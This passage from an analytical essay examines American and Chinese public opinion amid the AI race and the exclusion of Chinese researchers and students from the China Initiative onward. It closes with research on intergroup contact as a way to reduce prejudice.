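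But 71 percent of Americans still had an unfavorable view of China in March. In late November, 28 percent called China an enemy and another 32 percent called it unfriendly, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*.

In Pew's January survey, 60 percent of respondents called China a competitor, which is roughly how someone would see China if they accepted that there is a race but didn't consider China an enemy. Opinion of China has improved, but we can't tell from this trend how talk of a race affected it, because opinion might have improved faster without such talk.

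### Why did Americans warm to China?

The end of the pandemic is the simplest explanation, but it fits the timing of American opinion poorly. Li (2026) reports in *Global views of China and Xi improve as perceptions of US decline* that China's image has recovered from its pandemic lows in many countries. But in the United States, favorable views had already fallen from 38 percent in 2018 to 26 percent in spring 2019, before the pandemic and during the first trade war. They reached their lowest point in 2023, when most Americans had gone back to normal life.

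Pew also switched from telephone to online surveys during this period, and people gave less favorable answers online. In spring 2020, when Pew used both, 27 percent had a favorable view of China by phone and 19 percent online. If that gap has stayed the same, the 27 percent of March 2026 would be about 35 percent by phone. This rough calculation suggests that opinion has almost returned to its 2018 level, before the collapse. It is still well below 2011, when 52 percent had a favorable view.

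A fading pandemic doesn't explain opinion by generation very well either. Jin and Kafura's *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* tracks the share of each generation that considers China's rise a critical threat. Among baby boomers, it rose from 42 percent in January 2020 to 70 percent in 2023, and was still 62 percent in 2025. Only Generation Z, born from 1997 on, fell below its pre-pandemic level, from 50 to 34 percent. But the oldest members of that generation were about 23 in January 2020, and most were too young to take part, so the two figures largely describe different people.

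Dislike of Donald Trump explains more of the change, at least among Democrats. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, based mainly on a July 2025 survey, suggests three reasons for it. Democrats who accepted competition with China under Biden may not trust Trump's version of it. Democrats and independents were more worried about corruption and the state of American democracy than about any foreign country. Tariffs had also raised prices, which made trade with China look better.

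The figures support this account. The share of Democrats who wanted friendly cooperation with China rose 19 points in a year, to 66 percent, and 81 percent of Democrats opposed higher tariffs on Chinese goods. Silver and Clancy found that by March 2026 only 11 percent trusted Trump to make good decisions about China. Foreigners have reacted similarly. Views of the United States have worsened so much that people in most of the countries Pew surveyed now see China more positively (Miner 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*).

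Republicans' views of China also softened, which dislike of Trump can't explain. The share of Republicans calling China an enemy fell 14 points between spring 2024 and spring 2025, more than twice the drop among Democrats over the same period. The Democrats' larger drop came a year later. Republicans may have worried less about China once their own party was in charge.

Republicans' average rating of China rose from 20 in 2024 to 31 in 2026, perhaps partly because Trump took a friendlier tone toward Xi. But Trump's most loyal supporters have not followed him far. Kafura found that 63 percent of Republicans who identify with the "Make America Great Again" movement still wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation.

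Age matters in both parties. In January 2026, 55 percent of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32 percent of younger Republicans. Jin and Kafura point out that young Americans grew up with Chinese culture on social media, and that some joke about being in "a very Chinese time" of their lives. Yeung, reporting for CNN, also links the warmer polls to curiosity about Chinese entertainment. Generations replace each other too slowly to double a favorability rating in three years, so many young people must have changed their minds. Support for cooperation among Generation Z rose from 38 to 59 percent between 2024 and 2025.

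Media habits might explain part of the age gap. Li and Ang (2025), in *Media consumption patterns and public hostility toward China in the United States*, surveyed 1,225 US residents and measured hostility by both their feelings and the policies they supported. People who followed news about China on television, on the radio or in newspapers were more hostile, while people who regularly used online and social media were less hostile. Television may make people hostile, or people who already like China may seek out Chinese videos. A single survey also can't show that changing media habits caused the warming.

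These explanations therefore account fairly well for the Democratic shift but less well for the Republican one. None of them involves AI, which suggests that tariffs and party loyalty affect opinion of China much more than the technology race does.

### How much do Americans care about winning?

Race framing could also have little effect because most Americans don't consider the race very important. In June 2026, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. The share calling it extremely or very important was 26 percent among people under 30 and 56 percent among those 65 and over, and it was higher among Republicans (54 percent) than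 Democrats (34 percent). Older people and Republicans are also more likely to call China an enemy, but here too the hostility may have come before the concern about the race.

Many Americans think their country is already losing. In the same survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent said the United States was, though experts generally put the best American models ahead. Democrats, who are friendlier to China, were more likely than Republicans to think it was leading (43 percent against 30). Ralston's experiment might suggest the opposite pattern, because reading about China's military rise increased participants' resentment of Asian Americans. But people can admire another country's technology without feeling that their own is in decline.

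Enthusiasm appeared much stronger in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), in which 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. The results were nearly identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. The wording probably helps explain the difference from Pew, since a 6 out of 10 is not a strong opinion and respondents could support American leadership without giving anything up.

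RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI products such as ChatGPT considered American leadership in AI more important, even after adjustment for sex, education and age. They were no more or less worried than others about Chinese leadership in AI. RAND concludes that this worry comes from people's general view of China, not from fears about AI. If that is right, the race reflects existing distrust of China more than it adds to it.

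The conclusion may be too strong. RAND's own graph shows concern rising slightly with familiarity with AI. Familiarity is also a poor measure of exposure to race framing, because someone can use ChatGPT every day without having heard a politician talk about China.

American voters want both a lead over China in AI and stricter AI rules, but most choose the rules when pollsters ask them to pick between the two. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a poll of 2,702 registered voters that the firm Change Research conducted in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China, and more Republicans favored regulation on those terms than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

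Another poll found AI guardrails more popular than leading China in technology, but it deserves more caution. Jones (2026) discloses in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that a coalition of actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens paid for it. But the Chicago Council, which has no such stake, found similar unease in July 2026. In *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*, El Baz and Bach (2026) report that 52 percent of Americans thought there was too little regulation of technologies like AI. They also report that 51 percent considered AI a critical threat to the country, while only 41 percent said the same of China's territorial ambitions.

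Officials in Washington have used the race as a reason to hold back regulation, but most voters don't accept less regulation for the sake of the race. They do accept some of the race's other aims. In 2025, 68 percent supported banning sales of sensitive technology to China, and 58 percent called keeping America's technological edge a very important goal. In terms of securitization theory, Americans broadly agree that there is a contest but not that it justifies setting normal rules aside.

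### An experiment on the "arms race"

Polls can't isolate the effect of race talk, but one early experiment tried to measure what arms-race messages do. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018–19 study of American attitudes by the research group GovAI, began by telling every participant that analysts believed an AI arms race was starting between the United States and China. Some then read one of three versions of a short news article. In the first, a National Security Council official said the country should invest heavily to stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

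Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The official's call to stay ahead and Hawking's appeal to common humanity made little difference. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

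Strangely, only one of the two warnings about war worked. Participants may have trusted Musk more on technology, or the result may be partly chance. The comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that idea. It also did not measure opinions of Chinese people. And it dates from 2018, when few Americans had used a chatbot and far fewer had a settled opinion about AI.

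### Opinion in China has moved the other way

While Americans were warming to China, Chinese people grew more wary of the United States. For *Threat and Opportunity*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) surveyed 1,428 Chinese adults in the summer of 2025 and another 2,506 between late October and New Year's Day. The average rating of the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100, and the share who considered it a threat to China's national security rose from 61 to 73 percent.

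Relations between the governments were improving at the time. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and officials then opened talks on several disputes (Miller 2026, *Trump's China cacophony not music to American ears*). The summit evidently didn't reassure the public right away. But Zeller and colleagues treated the summer survey as a trial run, so the size of the change is uncertain. Some people in China may also be careful about what they tell a pollster.

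Respondents worried mostly about things other than AI. Of those who saw a threat, 83 percent named Taiwan and 80 percent named trade and economic influence, which would include the dispute over chips. But 68 percent of all respondents thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation. Only 29 percent said the same of education, despite decades of student exchange.

The researchers also asked how China should respond to American visa restrictions on Chinese students and workers. Forty percent wanted to restrict Americans in China in the same way, 32 percent wanted to leave the rules alone, and 28 percent wanted to encourage more Americans to come. So a majority did not want retaliation, but the largest group favored excluding people by nationality, even though those people had no say in American visa policy. Some respondents in that group may not have disliked Americans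 and may have just thought it fair to treat both sides alike.

Chinese people also seem less interested than others in international rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 2,000 people in each of seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are protecting a competitive advantage. Chinese respondents might also trust their own government more than an international body, and neither explanation would make their preference hostile to anyone.

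Rivalry can affect how people judge the technology itself. *One Schema, Two Verdicts* examines social media discussion, probably in China given the sanctions involved, of three cases: a sanctioned domestic hardware company, a foreign AI system and a domestic one. Discussion of the hardware company cast the country as a victim, and people carried that story over to the foreign AI, while they discussed the domestic AI with pride. In a preregistered experiment, messages about a technological threat lowered positive feelings toward the foreign system. Another experiment labeled the same model as a domestic product, a rival power's product or an international open-source project, and people judged it partly by the label. Disliking a rival's chatbot is very different from disliking its engineers, but these results show that talk of rivalry can change opinions of a system whose performance has not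 changed.

### Opinion of a government and opinion of a people

The questions in almost all of these polls are about "China" or "the United States". Someone who gives China a 20 may be thinking of Xi Jinping, factory jobs or Chinese neighbors, and the score doesn't show which. The Committee of 100's experiment with the two wordings suggests that respondents do not fully separate the government from the people. The warming since 2023 is therefore only indirect evidence about attitudes toward Chinese people.

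*Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,022 Americans that the Brookings Institution and the Chicago Council conducted between September 25 and October 5, 2026. Supporters of both US parties viewed the Chinese government and the Communist Party negatively but viewed the Chinese people favorably, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*.

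This is the best available sign that nine years of talk about an AI race have not turned Americans against Chinese people. There is no earlier reading to compare it to, so Americans could have viewed Chinese people more warmly in 2017. It is also easy to tell a pollster that you have nothing against ordinary Chinese people.

Questions about policy are a harder test because they concern how people should be treated. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 41 percent of Americans supported restricting Chinese students in the United States, down from 46 percent a year earlier. Support fell from 32 to 17 percent among Democrats but stayed at about 68 percent among Republicans. Many Republicans therefore probably think well of Chinese people in general but still support restricting Chinese students.

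## Who has already been shut out in the contest over technology?

The US government was investigating Chinese scientists as possible spies well before most Americans had heard of an AI race. Since then, both the United States and China have denied people visas, jobs and access to laboratories, saying they were protecting technology. Some of these measures punish individuals for their conduct, some restrict institutions such as universities with army ties, and some exclude everyone of a given nationality or ancestry. Only the last kind is category-based exclusion, but officials who set out to punish conduct have sometimes ended up excluding people by category.

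### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department announced the China Initiative on November 1, 2018. Its aim was to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and to protect critical infrastructure from risky foreign investment, according to the department's description, archived by the USC US-China Institute. In 2020 the head of the department's national security division told prosecutors in all 94 federal districts to bring such cases, according to *Testimony of John C. Yang* (Yang, 2026). Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, told a House committee that the department had no apparent basis for thinking such crimes were occurring in every district.

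In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* built a database of the Initiative's cases and found 77. Nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. By the magazine's count, fewer than a third of the 77 were paperwork cases about "research integrity", and others involved smuggling or hacking. Yang therefore goes too far in describing the vast majority of the cases without charges under the Act as research integrity cases.

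The paperwork cases did the most damage in universities. Typically, prosecutors accused a professor of fraud or false statements for failing to tell a university or a federal agency about a post or grant in China. Universities had usually handled such omissions themselves. Gorski and Toomey (2021) say these prosecutions turned employment and administrative matters into crimes.

Many of the cases failed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial. The jury deadlocked, and the judge then acquitted him. According to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*, prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, admitting that they could no longer meet their burden of proof. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist in Kansas, but judges had thrown out every count by 2024. The best-known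 academic the government convicted was Charles Lieber, a white American chemist at Harvard who had lied about his ties to a Chinese talent program.

The government had made similar mistakes before the Initiative. In 2015 FBI agents pointed guns at the wife and daughters of Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist and American citizen. Prosecutors accused Xi of passing sensitive technology to China, and he faced up to 80 years in prison. They dropped the case four months later. The government had also suspected Qian Xuesen in 1950.

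### How strong was the government's case?

The espionage was real, and Yang doesn't dispute it. In January 2022 FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cites his figures. An investigation isn't a finding of guilt, but there were also serious convictions. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine designs. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that cyber intrusions, theft by employees and sham collaborations form a single system.

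AI companies are now among the targets of theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while building a business in China. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, two years after the Initiative ended, so they evidently didn't need a country-specific program to bring such a case.

Ancestry is a poor guide to who spies for China. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from another think tank, lists 152 publicly reported incidents. Where the researchers could identify the people responsible, 45 percent were Chinese military or government employees and 30 percent were private Chinese citizens. Thirty-three percent of the cases involved people who weren't Chinese, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. (Some incidents fall into more than one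 group.)

It is harder to say whether prosecutors treated people of Chinese descent unfairly. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), by the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim, used names to estimate the ancestry of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act. By his estimate, people of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of those charged from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent afterward. SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* describes a larger dataset of 384 people charged through 2021. The rise in the Chinese share could reflect more bias, more theft for China's benefit, or both.

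Case outcomes are better evidence. If prosecutors demanded the same proof against everyone, cases should fail about equally often whatever the defendant's ancestry. Yang cites Kim's finding that defendants of Asian descent were twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have all charges dropped, or receive only probation for a false statement. This suggests that prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence. Prosecutors sometimes abandon a spying case to avoid revealing secrets in court, which could explain part of the gap if such cases more often involve China.

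Matthew Olsen, who took over the national security division under Biden, ended the Initiative on February 23, 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department. He conceded that grouping cases under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, but he did not admit actual bias. He promised closer supervision of academic cases and more lenience for researchers who corrected their own omissions.

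### Fear, departures and lost research

Far more scientists were investigated than appeared in court. The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, ran its own inquiries into undisclosed foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that the agency had flagged 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for them. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and nobody ran the same survey before the China Initiative began in 2018.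 The researchers also found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Some of that increase came before the Initiative, when China was already spending heavily to attract them.

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of political tension from that of China's growing appeal. They collected public CVs and publication records, used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese, and compared changes in that group after 2016 with changes in similar groups over the same years, so that any trend affecting all the groups equally would cancel out.

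After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The enrollment data end in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain the drop. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. Scientists in China who had relied on American research lost little or no output, so most of the measured loss was in the United States.

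The Initiative can't fully explain these effects, because many began two years before it. They also appeared among ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries, people with no professional ties to China, and probable Chinese Americans, whom the researchers identified by a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name. Applications and enrollments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Earlier research found no rise in visa refusals that would explain the decline. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people stayed away mainly because they expected hostility. That fits the evidence well, though no comparison group can fully account for how quickly Chinese universities were improving.

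The contest over AI may have prolonged the decline, but it can't have started it. Trump's 2016 campaign attacked China over trade, theft and spying, and Beijing did not publish its AI plan until the following year.

### Attempts to revive the program

Republicans in the House of Representatives have repeatedly tried to revive the Initiative. AIP, which covers science policy, quoted an official at Yang's organization as saying that one House-passed bill would re-establish it "in all but name". In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package, with an instruction in the accompanying report for the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies. Lawmakers dropped the instruction in January 2026 after civil rights groups objected, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community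 Victory* (2026) credits the reversal to a campaign by more than 1,000 professors, researchers and others.

The government may have resumed the practice since the China Initiative ended. At a panel in June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China (Seth 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Most had not led to charges. Fisher defended Gang Chen and now has many clients under investigation, so he would notice an increase early but might overestimate it. Nobody has published a count. Reporters could check the original Initiative's record because the Justice Department publicized its cases, but investigations that never lead to charges usually stay secret.

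Seth also reports that Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after federal agents asked questions. The timing alone doesn't establish a connection, but the death has added to other Chinese researchers' fears.

Other recent penalties are for proven conduct. *'Lack of moral character'* (Razdan, 2026) reports that a couple convicted of stealing trade secrets for China lost their American citizenship in spring 2026. Even this penalty isn't entirely neutral, because the government can take citizenship in this way only from immigrants.

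### Students as a bargaining chip

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or "studying in critical fields". He didn't define either group. The Party has about 100 million members, and a student could be linked to it through a parent's job. A machine learning student could reasonably assume that AI was a critical field.

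The policy lasted two weeks. On June 11, after trade talks in London, Trump said that Chinese students would remain welcome under a deal in which China would supply rare earth metals. In August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then in the country, which angered some of his supporters. If officials had really considered the students a danger, they would hardly have traded the policy away for minerals. The reversal helped the students, but it also showed them that their place at an American university depended on the next round of talks.

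An older restriction has lasted much longer. Since 2020, the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's program of merging civilian and military technology. Biden kept the rule, which targets institutions and covers many fields besides AI. But the government never published a full list of those institutions, and applicants can't change having enrolled at 18 in a university with army contracts. Georgetown University researchers estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year.

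About 266,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States in 2024–25, down from a peak of 373,000 five years earlier. The pandemic, cost and better universities in China all contributed to the fall, so these restrictions can't account for all of it.

### Land, loans and laboratories

Most of the openly category-based laws in the United States have nothing to do with AI. States have revived the alien land laws of the early twentieth century, which kept Asian immigrants from owning farms. *Geopolitical tensions fuel bias concerns* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes American advocates who count 525 bills since 2021 and about 28 states with laws in force. Yang's testimony cites a lower count from the American legal site Just Security, of more than 300 bills in 43 states. The definitions probably differ, but both counts indicate a national movement.

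Florida's 2023 law is among the harshest. A Chinese citizen who lives in the state on a work visa may buy only one home, on no more than two acres and at least five miles from a military base. A Chinese buyer who breaks the law risks five years in prison, while a Russian or Iranian buyer risks 60 days. Green card holders are exempt. Supporters fear spying near bases and foreign control of food. Chinese owners hold about 277,000 acres, or 0.03 percent of American farmland, which makes the concern about food look weak. It doesn't settle the concern about bases, where one well-placed building could matter.

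The Small Business Administration (SBA) also briefly treated Chinese people differently from other foreigners. In December 2025 it decided that foreigners could own up to 5 percent of a company receiving its loans, unless they were Chinese. From March 2026 it excluded all other foreigners too, by requiring every owner to be an American citizen or national living in the United States.

Government laboratories have also begun to exclude people by citizenship. A December 2024 law requires the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons to refuse entry to citizens of China and several other countries unless officials grant a waiver. In September 2025 NASA barred Chinese citizens, even those with valid visas, from its buildings and computer networks. The weapons laboratories do some of the government's most advanced AI research, so the law directly affects AI research. But Congress was mainly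 protecting nuclear secrets, and NASA officials spoke of a second space race, to the moon.

### Who may work on AI?

No American law bars Chinese citizens from working at private AI companies, and many of the leading researchers at those companies grew up in China. But older export rules make some Chinese citizens harder to hire. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats it as an export to China. The company may need a license for this, so a cautious employer may hire someone else.

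The chip controls of October 2022 also barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rule applies to any citizen or permanent resident, but most of those affected were Chinese Americans who had gone to work in China. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies. Some of them had to choose between their careers and their American citizenship.

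AI companies have added rules of their own. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to any company more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever it was based. The rule depends on a company's ownership rather than its employees' nationality, so a Chinese programmer at a German bank can still use Claude but a Singaporean at a Chinese-owned firm can't. Even so, a policy against a government can drive people away. A few weeks later Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, attributed about 40 percent of the decision to Anthropic's statements describing China as an adversary. This is one person's account, and Yao moved to another American company.

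### A delegate and a chief executive

On April 30, 2026, two Republican members of Maryland's House of Delegates, Mark Fisher and Brian Chisholm, posted a 13-minute video about a Democratic colleague, Chao Wu. Wu, who was born in China and has a doctorate in engineering, had introduced a bill in 2025 that would have required generative AI developers to disclose where they got their training data. The bill had eight other sponsors and died in committee. California had already passed a similar law.

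Fisher said the bill would force companies to reveal trade secrets, and he and Chisholm suggested Wu was a Chinese spy, according to Maryland Matters' *Md. lawmakers condemn ‘deeply offensive,’ ‘racist’ video targeting immigrant delegate*. As evidence, they cited a Washington Examiner article about a student group Wu had led about 20 years earlier, which the State Department had linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Banner reports that they also used a slur for Chinese communists and that Chisholm put on a mock Chinese accent. Wu said the claims were untrue.

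Chisholm replied that the video was "not about race" and raised legitimate questions about foreign influence. He pointed to Eileen Wang, the former mayor of Arcadia, California, whom prosecutors had just charged with acting as an illegal agent of China. She reached a plea deal. But prosecutors accused Wang of specific acts at the direction of Chinese officials, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns of CCP Influence After California Mayor Charged* (2026). Fisher and Chisholm's evidence against Wu was an old club membership and an ordinary bill. The chamber's Republican leader said he had "no reason to believe" that Wu was connected to the Chinese government.

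This is the clearest case of AI race framing spilling over into prejudice, since the two delegates treated a Chinese American's support for AI regulation as a sign of disloyalty. Their own party's leader contradicted them.

The suspicion behind this exclusion seems to be growing. Zhao cites a 2025 survey in which 40 percent of Americans thought Asian Americans were more loyal to their countries of origin than to the United States, double the share in 2021. Pew found that favorable views of China were equally common in both years, so suspicion of Asian Americans can apparently rise without a change in public opinion of China.

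The questioning of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's Taiwan-born chief executive, is harder to classify. On December 3, 2026, senators asked Huang about Nvidia chips reaching China, sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. He testified that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had obeyed the export rules.

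These questions are about conduct, and a white executive with the same customers and relationship would have faced most of them. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main issue was how Huang had raised profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The harshest line of the day, quoted in the title of Scripps News' *'You sold out your country'* (2026), at least implied that the United States was Huang's country, whereas Fisher and Chisholm did not treat it as Wu's. Whatever the senators intended, viewers who already doubt Chinese Americans may still remember the hearing as confirming their doubts.

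### China's own restrictions

China has restricted Chinese AI experts more directly than the United States has. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain one of them as leverage. They had in mind the case of Meng Wanzhou, an executive at the Chinese technology company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at Washington's request and who spent almost three years fighting extradition. In March 2025, *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

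These limits depend on a person's job and nationality, and they apply to people accused of nothing. They are tied to AI more clearly than almost any American restriction on individuals. The Chinese government is treating its researchers as valuable property, not despising them, but a scientist who can't attend a conference in San Diego still loses something, and American colleagues lose the chance to meet the people they hear described as rivals.

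Chinese citizens who studied abroad can face suspicion when they come home. In April 2025 Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric, told shareholders that the company would never hire graduates returning from overseas because "there are spies among them". Many people in China criticized the remark online. That year, Guangdong province also left foreign universities off the list for one of its recruitment programs for future officials. There is too little evidence to say how many employers share Dong's view, and some may prefer local graduates because they cost less or know the market better. But a Chinese engineer with a Stanford degree who loses a job in California for being Chinese could now also be turned down in Guangdong for having lived in the United States.

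Beijing has also tried to attract foreigners. In October 2025 it created the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers come without a job offer. As in the Cold War, a government that needs talent has a reason to welcome foreigners even while it distrusts some of its own citizens.

### Ranking countries by their access to chips

The rivalry has also restricted people in countries that have no part in it. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three groups by access to advanced AI chips:

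- Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy almost without limit.
- About 120 countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Kenya and Brazil, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.
- China, Russia and about 20 others could buy practically none.

Officials wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries, and the Megaspeed affair suggests their worry was reasonable. The rule did not exclude anyone because of ancestry, and a Polish researcher could still use American chips in Berlin. If it narrowed concern, it did so by giving less weight to foreigners' welfare. How much harm it would have done is uncertain. Most countries in the middle group were far below the cap, and a university in Nairobi is far more likely to be limited by its budget than by an American quota. Poland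 and India had more to lose because they had serious plans for large data centers.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration began to negotiate with countries individually instead. That November it allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had promised large investments in the United States, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each. The export program for "trusted partners" took a similar approach.

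Poland and India are better off without the cap. The change may matter little for poorer countries, which can't afford many chips and have little to offer in return. The old ranking at least gave every country in the middle group the same allowance, while bargaining favors governments with oil wealth.

### Conduct, institutions or category

| Measure | Began | Who or what it targets | Link to AI |
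|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions for stealing trade secrets | 1996 | Conduct | Older, but now includes AI secrets |
| China Initiative's university cases | 2018 | Conduct on paper, often ties to China in practice | Weak |
| Graduate visa ban over military ties | 2020 | Institutions | Partial |
| State land laws | 2021 onward | Category | None |
| Ban on Americans helping Chinese chipmakers | 2022 | Conduct | Direct |
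| Plan to revoke Chinese students' visas | 2025, dropped | Category | Partial |
| Weapons laboratories and NASA | 2025 | Category | Partial for the laboratories, none for NASA |
| SBA loan rules | 2025 | Category, first Chinese owners and then all foreigners | None |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | 2025 | Institutions | Direct |
| Chip access by country | 2025, withdrawn | Countries | Direct |
| Chinese travel advice | 2025 | Category, by nationality and job | Direct |
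| Gree's refusal to hire returnees | 2025 | Category, by place of study | None |
| Accusations against Chao Wu | 2026 | Category | Direct |
| Senate questions to Jensen Huang | 2026 | Conduct | Direct |

American rules made specifically for the AI contest mostly target chips, companies and countries. Those that exclude people by nationality mostly grew out of older fears about spying, farmland and nuclear secrets. So much of the exclusion of Chinese people from the United States was already in place when the AI race began, and the race has not so far produced a large new one.

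That is only partly reassuring, because officials can extend an existing rule more easily than they can invent one. The weapons laboratories already deny entry to Chinese citizens. If the US government came to regard private AI laboratories as equally sensitive, it could apply the same rule to them, and they employ far more Chinese researchers.

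## What reduces hostility and exclusion while a rivalry continues?

The United States and China are unlikely to stop competing over AI soon, so remedies need to work while the two countries still distrust each other. Psychologists have run hundreds of studies on how to make people less hostile to another group. There is much less evidence on how to stop officials from excluding people, and most of it is historical, though fairer visa rules would help a student who can't get a visa more than a friendlier public would.

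### Contact between groups

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice when both sides meet as equals, cooperate toward a common goal and have the support of the authorities. Later research suggests that contact works mainly by making people less anxious about the other group and better able to see its point of view, and less by teaching them facts about it.

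Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006). People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about -0.21, somewhat stronger than the one Godefroidt found between terrorism and hostility. Allport's conditions made contact more effective at reducing prejudice but weren't essential.

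People who dislike a group tend to avoid it, which could explain a correlation between contact and lower prejudice even if contact had no effect. In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Paluck, Green and Green therefore reviewed only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured prejudice at least a day later. In the 27 they found, contact usually reduced prejudice, but it reduced racial and ethnic prejudice less than other kinds. None of the experiments tested racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, the age group that includes nearly everyone who writes visa rules.

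Two newer field trials used sports teams. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa assigned Christian soccer players displaced by the Islamic State group to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslims. Six months after the trial ended, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But they were hardly more likely to eat at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, so their comfort with Muslim players had not extended much to Muslim strangers.

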